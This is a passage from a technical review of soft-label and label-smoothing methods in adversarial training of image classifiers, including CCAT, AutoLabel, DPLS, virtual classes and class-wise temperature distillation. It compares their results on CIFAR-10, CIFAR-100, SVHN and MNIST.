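Stutz and colleagues tested CCAT on 1,000 images from each data set. For each type of perturbation, they ran seven attacks with up to 50 random restarts and 5,000 steps, and counted an image as an error if any attempt produced a mistake that passed the threshold. They divided the number of errors by the number of images with at least one version within the budget that passed.

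The table gives error rates in percent. All columns except the clean one involve rejection. CCAT trains only on ℓ∞ attacks. The ℓ2 attacks limit the Euclidean length of the perturbation, and the ℓ0 attacks limit the number of pixels that change. "Adversarial training" means training with hard labels on half clean and half adversarial images.

| Images and method | Clean | ℓ∞, as in training | Larger ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ0 |
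|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, adversarial training | 0.5 | 1.7 | 100.0 | 81.5 | 23.9 |
| MNIST, CCAT | 0.3 | 7.4 | 11.9 | 0.3 | 14.8 |
| SVHN, adversarial training | 3.4 | 56.0 | 88.4 | 99.4 | 73.6 |
| SVHN, CCAT | 2.9 | 39.1 | 53.1 | 29.0 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 16.6 | 62.7 | 93.7 | 98.4 | 74.4 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 15.2 | 43.5 | 81.0 | 70.9 | 36.9 |
| CIFAR-10, CCAT | 10.1 | 68.4 | 92.4 | 52.2 | 23.0 |

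CCAT has the lowest clean error on all three data sets and does much better against types of attack not used in its training. But on CIFAR-10 it does worse than ordinary adversarial training against the attack it was designed to resist, and doubling that attack's budget defeats it almost completely. TRADES does far better at both budgets, although its network had about ten times as many weights.

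These figures are not comparable with ordinary robust accuracy, because a rejected attack doesn't count as an error. When Stutz and colleagues removed the threshold, CCAT's robust error on CIFAR-10 was 95.0%, compared with 61.3% for adversarial training. Qin and colleagues trained their own CCAT network and measured a robust accuracy of 0%. If a model must always answer, its wrong answers count as errors even when its confidence is low. A CCAT model gives no answer for a rejected image, so the user needs another way to handle it.

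The results also depend heavily on the strength of the attack. On SVHN, CCAT had an error of 4.0% under a 40-step attack started from the clean image, 22.8% with 1,000 steps, and 39.1% under all the attacks together. The corresponding errors for ordinary adversarial training were 38.4%, 49.9% and 56.0%. Since CCAT's error rose almost tenfold under stronger attacks, it may well rise further under an attack that nobody has tried.

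In *Using Reed-Muller Codes for Classification with Rejection and Recovery*, Fentham, Parker and Ryan (2023) later tested CCAT with standard attacks, which are not designed to produce confident mistakes and so are easier for it to withstand. On MNIST, CCAT would have correctly classified 91% of images with perturbations of up to 0.05 made to fool another network, but with a threshold of 0.3 or more, it rejected all of them. This follows from the training labels, which in the original MNIST settings give the original class a share of only 0.25 at a perturbation of 0.05, one-sixth of the budget.

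### Learning the share from held-out images

CCAT fixes in advance how quickly the share falls. AutoLabel, Qin and colleagues' method, adjusts it during training by checking the network's calibration. A network is well calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%, and likewise at other confidence levels. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures departures from this. It is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence, with larger groups given more weight.

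With a single budget, a rule based on perturbation size would give nearly every image the same label, because PGD almost always pushes at least one pixel value to the limit. AutoLabel therefore draws a new budget for each training image, anywhere between 0 and a maximum, and divides the range into ten intervals. Each interval has its own share for the original class, which starts at 1. After every epoch, the method attacks a set of held-out images with perturbations from each interval and updates the share:

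new share = old share − α · ECE · sign(confidence − accuracy)

Suppose α is 0.5, and in one interval the network is 80% confident but 60% accurate. If it is overconfident by the same amount in every interval, ECE is 0.2 and the original class's share falls by 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. If it were underconfident, the share would rise. The method keeps the share between the measured accuracy and 1, then divides the remaining probability evenly among the other classes.

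AutoLabel softens labels according to how often the attack fools the network, not how often it would confuse a person. If PGD succeeds against 40% of the held-out images, their labels soften even if every image still looks like its original class. The method also gives the original class the same probability for every image in an interval, so it cannot pick out the few that have really moved towards another class.

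Qin and colleagues compared the rules at two training budgets, always testing with PGD at 0.03. Each table entry gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under attack, in percent. In the row for varied budgets, training uses hard labels but draws the budgets at random, as AutoLabel does.

| Training labels | CIFAR-10, budget 0.03 | CIFAR-10, budget 0.1 | CIFAR-100, budget 0.03 | CIFAR-100, budget 0.1 |
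|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, one budget | 86.9 / 47.6 | 61.6 / 42.6 | 60.3 / 23.6 | 40.0 / 22.3 |
| Hard, varied budgets | 89.5 / 46.9 | 81.4 / 43.0 | 65.1 / 23.0 | 52.9 / 25.0 |
| Fixed smoothing | 86.7 / 52.3 | 61.0 / 36.2 | 61.2 / 27.4 | 39.6 / 23.8 |
| AutoLabel | 90.0 / 50.1 | 85.2 / 48.5 | 66.2 / 24.5 | 62.6 / 29.0 |

At the usual budget, fixed smoothing is more robust and AutoLabel has better clean accuracy. But most of this advantage in clean accuracy comes from varying the budget, which also works with hard labels. On CIFAR-10, varying the budget added 2.6 points to clean accuracy, while the learned labels added another 0.5 points to clean accuracy and 3.2 to robustness. AutoLabel is most useful at the larger training budget, where it leads on both measures. At that budget, fixed smoothing makes the CIFAR-10 network less robust than hard labels do.

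AutoLabel also improves calibration, though fixed smoothing achieves most of the same improvement. In a separate experiment with a maximum budget of 0.01, ECE on CIFAR-100 images degraded by effects such as blur and noise was 13.5% with hard labels, 6.7% with fixed smoothing and 6.2% with AutoLabel.

### A share that falls with the difficulty of the image

Difficulty proportional label smoothing (DPLS), which Lee and colleagues introduced, ignores the size of the perturbation and looks at the original image. During the first 90 epochs of adversarial training, it records how often the network misclassifies each clean training image. It uses clean images because the adversarial versions change with every epoch. It then rescales these counts s so that the easiest image scores 0 and the hardest scores 1:

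d = (s − s_min)/(s_max − s_min)

The original class's share is

share = 1 − (1 − h) · d

where h is the share for the hardest image. Suppose h is 0.5, the network never misclassified the easiest image, and it misclassified the hardest in all 90 epochs. An image it got wrong in 18 epochs then has a difficulty of 0.2 and keeps a share of 0.9. One it got wrong in 45 epochs keeps 0.75. In the CIFAR-10 experiments with h = 0.5, the average share was about 0.9, so the method concentrates the smoothing on a minority of images.

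The new labels apply from epoch 90, ten epochs before the first cut in the learning rate, which is about when robust overfitting begins. Starting much earlier lowers accuracy. When Lee and colleagues fixed the labels after ten epochs, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 84.1% instead of 87.1%.

### Why hard images might do harm

DPLS rests on the claim that an adversarially trained network can fit hard images only by memorising their labels. Part of the argument concerns how much each image influences the weights. With a hard label, this influence is one minus the probability of the correct class. In a simple two-class model, it is 0.27 for a hard image with a score margin of 1 over the boundary and 0.02 for an easier one with a margin of 4. If an attack lowers both margins by 1, the values become 0.50 and 0.05. The gap between them widens from 0.25 to 0.45, so the hard image has more influence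 on training than before.

To test for memorisation, Lee and colleagues trained one network on all of CIFAR-10 and another without the 5,000 hardest images. Under attack, the first network reached up to 100% accuracy on those images, and the second got 0%. Networks classified many easy images correctly without having trained on them. This contrast is partly due to selection, since the hardest images are by definition those that networks tend to get wrong. But the 0% result shows that nothing the second network learned from the other 45,000 images helped it classify the hard ones under attack.

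Another experiment compared training on only the 10,000 hardest images with training on only the 10,000 easiest. Ordinary training on the hard images gave 77.6% clean accuracy, almost as good as the 78.5% from the easy images. Adversarial training on the hard images gave 19.9% clean accuracy and only 8.7% robust accuracy, below the 10% expected from guessing. On the easy images, it gave 61.6% clean and 39.6% robust accuracy. The hard images therefore contain features that help classify new images, but an attack can easily reverse those features.

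Lee and colleagues also offer a mathematical model, but it is weaker evidence than their experiments. In the model, hard images have no robust features, only fragile ones and a "memorisation feature" that is reliable in training and unreliable afterwards. They prove that adding such images lowers robust accuracy, but the proof requires a nonzero constant in the classifier's score, and in a model whose two classes mirror each other, the best value for that constant is zero. They also give a proof that the original class's share should be proportional to the strength of an image's robust features, and so should fall as difficulty rises. This proof is doubtful too, because it minimises a function that is linear in each share. Such a function reaches its minimum at one end of the allowed range, which would mean fully softening some images' labels and leaving the rest unchanged.

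The most direct approach removes images late in training. On CIFAR-10, dropping the 10,000 hardest images raised robust accuracy under A³ from 51.8% to 53.4%, while dropping the 10,000 easiest lowered it to 49.7%. Dropping the hard images also cut clean accuracy from 87.2% to 84.7%. Robustness improved until about 20% of the images had been removed, then declined, and this turning point varied with the perturbation budget. Softening labels by degrees, instead of removing images, avoids having to find that point.

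The hardest images are unevenly spread over the classes, so pruning them changes the mix of classes. In a test with TRADES, dropping the hardest tenth of all images raised robust accuracy from 54.1% to 54.6%, while dropping the hardest tenth of each class raised it to only 54.2%. Some of the benefit of pruning may therefore come from the changed mix. DPLS doesn't appear to improve accuracy at the expense of the hardest classes, though. On the five hardest (bird, cat, deer, dog and frog), it raised robust accuracy from 36.0% to 39.4%, a larger gain than on the other five.

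### What DPLS achieves

Lee and colleagues compared hard labels, pruning, fixed smoothing and DPLS on four data sets, including STL-10, a small set of larger photographs in ten classes. They set fixed smoothing to roughly the same average amount as DPLS, so the two differ mainly in how they distribute the smoothing. Each entry gives robust accuracy in percent, first under PGD and then under A³, with a budget of 8/255. "Standard" means adversarial training as done by Mądry and colleagues.

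| Data set and training | Hard labels | Pruning | Fixed smoothing | DPLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 56.4 / 51.8 | 56.2 / 52.6 | 57.2 / 52.0 | 58.4 / 54.0 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 58.5 / 54.1 | 58.0 / 54.6 | 58.7 / 54.0 | 59.3 / 55.2 |
| CIFAR-100, standard | 31.8 / 27.4 | 31.6 / 28.1 | 32.3 / 27.7 | 35.1 / 29.3 |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 33.2 / 28.1 | 33.5 / 29.0 | 33.3 / 27.8 | 34.5 / 29.7 |
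| SVHN, standard | 52.9 / 35.2 | 55.5 / 40.9 | 66.2 / 38.4 | 76.5 / 42.0 |
| SVHN, TRADES | 59.1 / 47.5 | 60.3 / 47.8 | 59.7 / 46.4 | 59.4 / 49.1 |
| STL-10, standard | 36.5 / 33.1 | 35.3 / 33.2 | 35.7 / 32.1 | 38.3 / 34.8 |
| STL-10, TRADES | 36.3 / 33.2 | 37.4 / 34.9 | 37.9 / 34.0 | 39.9 / 36.1 |

DPLS has the highest robust accuracy under A³ in all eight rows, 1.1 to 6.8 points above hard labels. Clean accuracy changed by −0.8 to +2.5 points. Fixed smoothing applied a similar amount of smoothing but lowered robust accuracy under A³ in four rows, so it matters which images are smoothed.

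The SVHN result for standard training warrants caution because DPLS added 23.7 points under PGD but only 6.8 under A³, a pattern that Lee and colleagues themselves compare to gradient masking.

On CIFAR-10, scoring difficulty by counting mistakes gave an A³ accuracy of 54.0%. Other ways of scoring it gave 52.7% to 53.4%, which still beat hard labels, so the ranking of images evidently matters more than the exact formula. DPLS also combines well with other remedies for overfitting. It reached 54.0% in a longer run of 200 epochs, and averaging the network's weights over the course of training raised this to 55.9%.

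### Memorisation or wrong labels

Dong and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to perturbed images keeping their original labels when those labels no longer fit. Lee and colleagues attribute it to the network memorising individual images from which it can learn nothing robust. Both accounts predict that larger budgets will increase overfitting and that softer labels on hard images will help. Their predictions differ for images that are difficult for a network but clear to people, such as a cat in an unusual pose. Softening the labels of these images should help if memorisation causes the overfitting but not if wrong labels do, and nobody has run this test.

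When Lee and colleagues gave random labels to the 5,000 hardest CIFAR-10 images, robust accuracy under A³ at the end of training fell only from 46.1% to 45.7%. Removing the images raised it to 48.8%. The small drop is some indirect evidence against the view that the amount of label noise drives overfitting, because so many extra wrong labels should then have done more damage. The result could still fit that view if the attack had already made the original labels useless for the altered images. The labels were useful for clean images, though, since randomising them lowered clean accuracy from 86.8% to 82.3%.

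A comparison with reweighting is more informative. Lee and colleagues kept the hard labels but gave hard images less weight in the loss. With standard training, this raised A³ accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 51.8% to 53.2%, against 54.0% for DPLS. With TRADES, it went from 54.1% to 54.9%, against 55.2%. So well over half of the gain from DPLS comes from reducing the influence of hard images, which doesn't require soft labels. This fits the memorisation account well, but it doesn't refute the other one, because giving less weight to mislabelled images would help too. Soft labels have a clearer advantage in clean accuracy, which was 87.1% with DPLS and 86.1% with reweighting under standard training.

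### Choosing a rule and adjusting it

The choice depends mainly on what the classifier has to do. If it may refuse to answer, and someone can handle the refusals, CCAT protects against unfamiliar types of attack and has good clean accuracy. If the classifier must always answer, CCAT is the wrong choice, and DPLS has the best evidence when there is a single known perturbation budget, partly because it was tested with a strong attack. AutoLabel suits training on large perturbations or a wide range of sizes, and applications that rely on the network's confidence scores. Fixed smoothing is still a useful comparison, since a more elaborate rule should beat it when the original class keeps a similar average share of the probability.

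When labels are softened too little, robust accuracy after the first cut in the learning rate rises on the hardest training images but falls on held-out images. The network also tends to be overconfident on attacked held-out images, which AutoLabel's calibration check can reveal no matter which rule produced the labels.

Too much softening usually hurts clean accuracy before robust accuracy. When Lee and colleagues lowered the hardest image's share in standard training on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy stayed near 87% down to a share of 0.5, then fell to 86.1% at 0.3 and 85.2% at 0.1. Robust accuracy under A³ peaked at 54.3% with a share of 0.3 and fell to 53.9% at 0.1. With TRADES, robust accuracy was still rising slightly at 0.1, but clean accuracy was 1.6 points lower than with hard labels.

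The training loss is a poor guide to either problem because its lowest possible value depends on the label. If the original class keeps 0.9 and nine others divide the rest equally, the loss cannot go below 0.54 even when the network fits the labels perfectly. Subtracting the label's entropy from the loss allows a fair comparison between rules.

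## Spreading the remaining probability over several classes

With two classes, the original class's probability determines the whole label. If a perturbed photograph keeps 0.7 for "cat" and the only other class is "dog", then "dog" gets 0.3. In CIFAR-10, the 0.3 is split among nine other classes, and in CIFAR-100, among 99. The rules described so far, including CCAT, all split it evenly, regardless of which class the image now resembles.

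### Why many classes are harder than two

A label over K classes has K − 1 unknown probabilities, since all K must sum to 1. Setting the original class's probability leaves eight unknown for a CIFAR-10 image and 98 for a CIFAR-100 image.

The earlier example with two bell curves extends to three classes in a plane. Suppose classes A, B and C are equally common, and each has a normal distribution with variance 1 in every direction, centred at (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 3) respectively. The true probability of a class at any point is proportional to exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance to its centre. At (0.1, 0), just on A's side of the boundary with B, the squared distances are 0.81, 1.21 and 9.01, so the true probabilities are 0.545, 0.446 and 0.009.

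Suppose label smoothing gives A the right share, 0.545. B and C then get 0.228 each, which is about half of what B should get and 25 times what C should get. The smoothed label is still closer to the true distribution than the hard label is, with a total variation distance of 0.219 compared with 0.455. If A and B were the only classes, giving A the right share would have made the label exact.

The direction of the attack matters too. The table shows one example of class A that starts at (0.7, 0.8) and moves the same distance in each of two directions.

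| Position | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.8), before the attack | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| (0.1, 0.8), after a push of 0.6 to the left | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| (0.7, 1.4), after a push of 0.6 upwards | 0.54 | 0.13 | 0.33 |

Suppose an image of class A is perturbed in two different ways. A keeps about half of the probability in both cases, but the second most likely class is B in one and C in the other. A rule based only on the size of the perturbation or the difficulty of the original image would give both perturbed images the same label. PGD moves an image in whatever direction raises the current network's loss, so it can push the same cat image towards "dog" in one epoch and "deer" in another. An accurate label therefore has to change with each attack. If the labels are estimated from the network's own predictions, the bound on their error grows with the number of classes.

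For unaltered inputs, human annotators can supply the probabilities of the other classes. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, trained classifiers on the full spread of human annotations for three data sets, including CIFAR-10H, a collection of many people's labels for CIFAR-10 images. In every case, these classifiers were at least as accurate as those trained on the majority vote, and they were uncertain about the same inputs as people were. Perturbed training images have no such annotations, so researchers have proposed formulas for setting the probabilities instead.

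### Formulas for dividing the remainder

Goibert and Dohmatob (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing*, write all such labels in one form:

q = (1 − r) · (hard label) + r · q′

Here r is the probability taken from the original class, and q′ is the distribution that divides it. In standard label smoothing, q′ is uniform. Goibert and Dohmatob add an "adversarial" version, which gives all of r to the class with the lowest score, and a "second-best" version, which gives it all to the highest-scoring wrong class. Their "Boltzmann" version lies between the adversarial and uniform versions, depending on a temperature T.

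*Bilateral Adversarial Training* (Wang and Zhang, 2018) had already proposed weighting each wrong class by vₖ = −log pₖ, which is large when the network gives the class a low probability. *Addressing Neural Network Robustness with Mixup and Targeted Labeling Adversarial Training* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2020) uses attacks that aim for a chosen class and gives that class the remaining probability. *Training Deep Neural Networks with Virtual Smoothing Classes* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues) gives the remaining probability to extra classes that don't correspond to anything in the data.

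The table shows the result of each formula at the point (0.1, 0), with r = 0.455 and a network whose predictions equal the true probabilities. The last column gives the total variation distance from the true distribution (0.545, 0.446, 0.009).

| Rule | q′ | Label for A, B, C | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 1/(K − 1) for each wrong class | 0.545, 0.228, 0.228 | 0.219 |
| Bilateral | proportional to vₖ − v_min + γ, with γ = 0.01 | 0.545, 0.001, 0.454 | 0.445 |
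| Adversarial | 1 for the lowest-scoring class | 0.545, 0, 0.455 | 0.446 |
| Boltzmann, T = 1 | proportional to exp(−zₖ/T) | 0.545, 0.009, 0.446 | 0.437 |
| Second-best | 1 for the highest-scoring wrong class | 0.545, 0.455, 0 | 0.009 |
| Attack's target | 1 for the target class, here B | 0.545, 0.455, 0 | 0.009 |
| Virtual classes | 1/V for each of V extra classes | 0.545, 0, 0 (the extra classes get 0.455) | 0.455 |

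The second-best rule does well here because only one class besides A has much probability. The bilateral, adversarial and Boltzmann rules reverse the order of B and C. At T = 1, the Boltzmann label is the true distribution with B and C swapped. At (0, 1.33), where all three classes are equally likely, the even split is exactly right, while the second-best rule gives 0.67 to either B or C and nothing to the other.

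### Labels that maximise the loss

The reversal occurs because these rules aim to attack the label as well as the image. For a fixed image, the cross-entropy loss is Σₖ qₖvₖ, a weighted sum of the values vₖ. An attacker who may move only a probability of r maximizes this loss by moving all of it to the class with the largest v, which is the class the network considers least likely. In the true label distribution, the classes that gain probability after an attack are instead those the image has come to resemble.

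Bilateral Adversarial Training perturbs the image towards the most likely wrong class, so a cat might move towards "dog" while most of the remaining probability in its label goes to classes like "truck". One of Wang and Zhang's tests supports this choice of target. A one-step attack aimed at the most likely wrong class cut a network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 55.4%, while one aimed at the least likely class left it at 75.5%. They suggest that a small change can rarely make an image look like a very different class. By the same reasoning, a label that favours classes like "truck" over "dog" describes the altered cat poorly.

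These labels are better understood as a penalty on confidence. Goibert and Dohmatob show that, for any number of classes, training on a label of this form is the same as training on the hard label with an added penalty:

loss = −log p_y + r · ( z_y − Σₖ q′ₖ zₖ )

The penalty is the gap between the labelled class's score and the average score of the classes that receive the remaining probability. The adversarial rule therefore penalises the gap between the labelled class and the lowest-scoring class, which compresses the whole range of scores. The second-best rule penalises the margin that an attack has to overcome, the labelled class's lead over its closest rival.

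Compressing a network's scores shrinks their gradients, which Goibert and Dohmatob argue makes the network harder to attack, but it also shrinks the gap between two scores that an attack has to close. If all the scores were ten times smaller, the gaps and gradients would be too, and the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction would be the same. To make a network more robust, a penalty on scores has to change the boundary between classes. A penalty that only weakens the gradients results in gradient masking.

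The test results don't rule this out. Goibert and Dohmatob used their labels in ordinary training on clean images, as a replacement for adversarial training that needs less computation. All the versions did better than hard labels against several attacks on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The adversarial and Boltzmann versions did best overall, though the differences were small. But Goibert and Dohmatob ran one of the strongest attacks for too few steps on two of the networks, and acknowledge that more steps would have broken those models.

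Wang and Zhang tested their labels in adversarial training, choosing r for each image so that the labelled class keeps at least β times the probability of any other class. With β = 9 and ten classes, r lies between 0.1 and 0.5. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with hard labels and their one-step attack reached 43.4% accuracy under 20-step PGD. An even split with r = 0.5 raised this to 53.3%, and the bilateral labels raised it to 55.3%. Softening the labels therefore accounted for about five-sixths of the gain, and the way the remaining probability was divided added the other two points.

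The bilateral method's advantage over ordinary multi-step adversarial training shrinks under stronger attacks. It was 7.0 points better under 20-step PGD but only 3.6 points better under a 200-step attack on the margin between scores. On SVHN, a version trained with the usual budget was 3.5 points better under 20-step PGD but 2.5 points worse under a 100-step margin attack. Longer training or a smaller training budget put it ahead again. These tests predate AutoAttack, so the robust accuracies may be too high.

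### Labels that follow the attack or the class

The method of Laugros and colleagues is closer to the idea of a corrected label. For every image, it picks a target class at random and takes one step towards it. The label then gives the target a share equal to the perturbation budget, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1:

q = (1 − ε) · (original class) + ε · (target class)

They draw ε at random between 0 and 0.025, so the target class never gets more than 2.5% of the probability. They base this limit on the brightness scale rather than on an estimate of how far the image has moved towards the target class. They justify the label by arguing that images contain faint patterns that predict the class well but people barely notice. A targeted attack adds such patterns for the target class, so a label that leaves this class out contradicts part of what is in the image.

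Laugros and colleagues trained one network per method on 100 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. With targeted attacks, clean accuracy was 68.3% with hard labels, 67.1% when a small amount of probability was split evenly among classes, and 69.4% when the same amount went to the attack's target class. Where the probability goes therefore seems to matter even when the amount is tiny, though a difference of one or two points between single training runs could be partly luck. The comparison covers only clean accuracy. Under ten-step PGD with a budget of 0.04, the network trained with the target in its labels kept only about a tenth of its clean accuracy, which they attribute to the one-step attack used in training.

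Another way to favour similar classes is to learn one soft label per class. In *Delving Deep into Label Smoothing*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2020) object to the even split because a cat is more like a dog than an automobile. Their method, designed for ordinary training, averages the network's predictions over all the cat images it classifies correctly in one epoch. It then mixes this average with the hard label and uses the result for every cat image in the next epoch. On CIFAR-100, this raised the accuracy of two networks by 1.6 and 2.1 points over hard labels. But because all cat images share one label, the label can't reflect whether an attack has pushed a particular image towards "dog" or "frog".

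### Extra classes that absorb the remainder

Zhou and colleagues divide the remaining probability, r, among V extra network outputs, which they call virtual classes, rather than among the real classes. V is usually the number of real classes. The label assigns 1 − r to the original class, r/V to each virtual class, and 0 to every other real class. At test time, the classifier discards the virtual outputs and predicts the real class with the highest score.

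They object that the even split pushes the scores of all the wrong classes towards the same value. For a photograph of a cat, the scores for "dog" and "truck" should differ, and a network that has learned to make them equal has lost information about which classes are alike. A virtual label still restrains the network's confidence by limiting the gap between the original class and the virtual ones, but it doesn't require the wrong real classes to have equal scores. It also doesn't show which class an altered image has come to resemble, because the original class is still the only real class with any probability.

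In standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the best r was 0.9, so with ten virtual classes, the original class gets only 0.10 and each virtual class gets 0.09.

AutoAttack overestimates the robustness of these networks because some of its attacks target particular wrong classes and waste attempts on the virtual ones. Zhou and colleagues therefore extended it to cover every real and virtual class. For TRADES on CIFAR-10, virtual labels seemed to raise robust accuracy from 54.0% to 57.1% under standard AutoAttack, but only to 54.8% under the extended version. An attacker can also ignore the virtual outputs, as the classifier does, so attacking only the real scores would be a more direct test.

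The table gives accuracy under the extended attack, in percent, for standard adversarial training.

| Labels | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 51.9 | 28.1 |
| Even split | 52.8 | 28.7 |
| Virtual classes | 53.2 | 29.0 |

As with Bilateral Adversarial Training, most of the gain comes from softening the labels at all. Virtual classes add another 0.3 or 0.4 points. They may help more when the network later serves as a teacher. In one test on CIFAR-100, a teacher trained with an even split was more robust than one trained on hard labels (26.5% against 25.8%), but its small student was less robust than the other teacher's (25.8% against 26.4%). The student of a teacher trained with virtual classes reached 26.7%. But with a larger student, the teacher trained with an even split did better than the one trained on hard labels, so an even split doesn't always harm the student.

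### Features that several classes share

None of these tests explains why dividing the remainder differently should affect robustness. Wei and colleagues offer an explanation based on features that classes share, such as the wheels of automobiles and trucks. They measured how much a network relies on these features at different stages of adversarial training.

The last layer of a classifier computes each class's score as a weighted sum of features, so every feature makes a separate contribution to the score. For an image of class i, if feature j has strength gⱼ and weight Wᵢⱼ, its contribution is gⱼWᵢⱼ. Wei and colleagues list these contributions for each attacked test image and average the lists within each class, which gives one vector Aᵢ per class. They then compare the classes by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones:

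C[i, j] = (Aᵢ · Aⱼ) / (‖Aᵢ‖ ‖Aⱼ‖)

If "automobile" and "truck" get their scores from the same features, their similarity C[i, j] is high. Class attribution similarity (CAS) is the sum of the positive values of C[i, j] over all ordered pairs of different classes. Ten classes give 90 such pairs, so the highest possible CAS is 90.

They trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs at each of three perturbation budgets. Each entry gives CAS, then robust accuracy in percent.

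| Stage of training | Budget 8/255 | Budget 12/255 | Budget 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch 10 | 16.7 / 36.9 | 15.6 / 29.8 | 14.4 / 23.8 |
| Best epoch | 25.6 / 47.8 | 18.9 / 38.7 | 17.5 / 31.3 |
| Last epoch | 9.0 / 42.5 | 8.7 / 34.1 | 8.4 / 28.1 |

At the usual perturbation budget, the network relied more and more on shared features until robust accuracy peaked at epoch 108. By the end of training, the average similarity between two classes had fallen from 0.28 to 0.10. The same decline appeared on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, with a different limit on the perturbation, and in a transformer. The decline was slight with a budget of only 2/255, which causes little overfitting, and also when a teacher supplied soft labels.

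With hard labels, the decline comes late because shared features reduce the loss at first. Early in training, the network may assign substantial probability to "frog" and "bird" for an attacked image of an automobile, and wheels help rule these out. Later, much of the remaining error is probability on "truck". Wheels increase that probability, so the network comes to depend on features that only automobiles have. A soft label that leaves some probability on "truck" weakens this effect.

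Wei and colleagues illustrate this with heat maps that show which parts of an image the network uses. In one image of a car, the network from the best epoch used most of the car, including the wheels. The network from the last epoch used only the roof, and an attack fooled it. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that many other images are not so clear to interpret.

Wei and colleagues also apply the explanation to very large budgets. They argue that a large budget stops the network from learning many shared features, so it has fewer to lose and overfits less. In the table, the fall in robust accuracy shrinks from 5.3 points to 4.6 and then 3.2 as the budget grows. But the best accuracy also shrinks, and the fall is between 10% and 12% of it at all three budgets. The table therefore only weakly supports this part of the argument.

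It is also unclear whether losing shared features causes robust overfitting or just accompanies it. If the network memorises individual images, as Lee and colleagues propose, it might drop shared features as a side effect. An experiment to find out would need to preserve the shared features directly, without changing the labels, and check whether robust accuracy still fell.

### A three-class model of shared features

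Wei and colleagues also analyse a small model with three classes. Each class has one feature of its own, and each pair of classes shares another. A feature present in an example follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and an absent feature is 0. The classifier computes a weighted sum of each class's features, with weight w₁ for the class's own feature and w₂ for each of its two shared ones.

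An attack with budget ε lowers the features that are present to an average of μ − ε and raises the absent ones to ε. The loss is the highest wrong score minus the right one, plus a penalty of (λ/2)(w₁² + w₂²) on large weights. On average it equals

(2ε − μ) · w₁ + (2ε − μ + σ/√π) · w₂ + (λ/2)(w₁² + w₂²)

The extra term σ/√π arises because each wrong class shares one feature with the right class. The attack exploits whichever of these two features happens to be stronger, and the larger of two independent normal draws exceeds the mean by σ/√π on average. Minimising the loss gives

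w₁ = (μ − 2ε)/λ and w₂ = (μ − 2ε − σ/√π)/λ

or w₂ = 0 if the formula would make it negative. With μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, the classifier stops using shared features once ε exceeds 0.359, but it uses each class's own feature for any budget up to 0.5.

Dropping the shared features lowers accuracy. At ε = 0.4, a classifier that ignores them ranks the right class above a given wrong class in 66% of attacked examples, compared with 71% for one that gives them the same weight as the other features. Minimizing the training loss produces the worse classifier because the loss measures the average gap between the scores rather than how often the right class scores higher.

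Label smoothing raises the limit. If β is the amount of smoothing, the classifier keeps using shared features up to

ε = ½ ( μ/(1 − β) − σ/√π )

which is 0.415 for β = 0.1. This supports soft labels, but it doesn't explain the decline during training, because the model compares budgets and has no early or late epochs. It also can't show how to divide the remainder. Every wrong class in the model shares exactly one feature with the right class, so there is no reason to favour either.

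### Sharper labels for hard classes

The amount of smoothing can also differ between classes. Adversarially trained networks are much more robust on some classes than on others, so average robustness can be high even when an attacker can easily defeat one class. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation*, found that hard classes need sharper labels than easy ones.

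In their first experiment, they trained one 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with r = 0.2 for every class and another with r = 0.05 for the hard classes and r = 0.35 for the easy ones. Both times, they split the remaining probability evenly among the other classes. Robust accuracy under PGD on the two hardest classes rose from 24.2% to 30.2% and from 30.9% to 39.1%, while the average barely changed, from 52.1% to 52.4%. A sharper label keeps pushing up a hard class's score after a softer label would have stopped.

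Their full method, anti-bias soft label distillation, takes its labels from a robust teacher and gives each class its own temperature. After each epoch, it updates the temperature τₖ of class k:

new τₖ = old τₖ − η · (Rₖ − R_mean) / max |Rⱼ − R_mean|

Here Rₖ is the student's average loss on attacked images of class k, R_mean is the mean over all classes, and the maximum runs over all classes j. With η = 0.1, the temperature of the class whose loss is furthest from the mean changes by 0.1 per epoch, and the others change by less. Classes with a high loss get a lower temperature and therefore a sharper label. All temperatures start at 1 and usually stay between 0.5 and 5. For teacher scores of 4, 1 and 0, the top class would get a probability of 0.997 at temperature 0.5 and 0.50 at temperature 5. Temperature never changes the order of the classes, so the teacher's scores still determine which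 wrong classes get more probability.

The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack, in percent, for the average class and the worst one. For CIFAR-100, "worst" means the worst tenth of the classes.

| Training | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, label smoothing | 47.2 | 18.0 |
| CIFAR-10, label smoothing adjusted by class | 46.1 | 25.7 |
| CIFAR-10, teacher | 51.3 | 25.5 |
| CIFAR-10, teacher adjusted by class | 50.3 | 31.0 |
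| CIFAR-100, teacher | 26.5 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-100, teacher adjusted by class | 25.4 | 5.6 |

The adjustment lowers average accuracy by about one point but improves accuracy on the worst classes considerably, with or without a teacher. Changes other than to the labels can also help these classes. When Zhao and colleagues also gave hard classes more weight in the loss and a larger perturbation budget, accuracy on the worst CIFAR-10 class reached 35.0%, with an average of 49.2% over all classes.

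This is compatible with DPLS, which softens the labels of hard images and still improved robustness on the five hardest classes. Hard images can occur in any class, and even a hard class contains many images that a network can learn. DPLS reduces the influence of images that the network could only memorise, while Zhao and colleagues strengthen the training signal for the whole class. A method could do both by keeping labels sharp for most cat images and softening them for the few that the network never learns.

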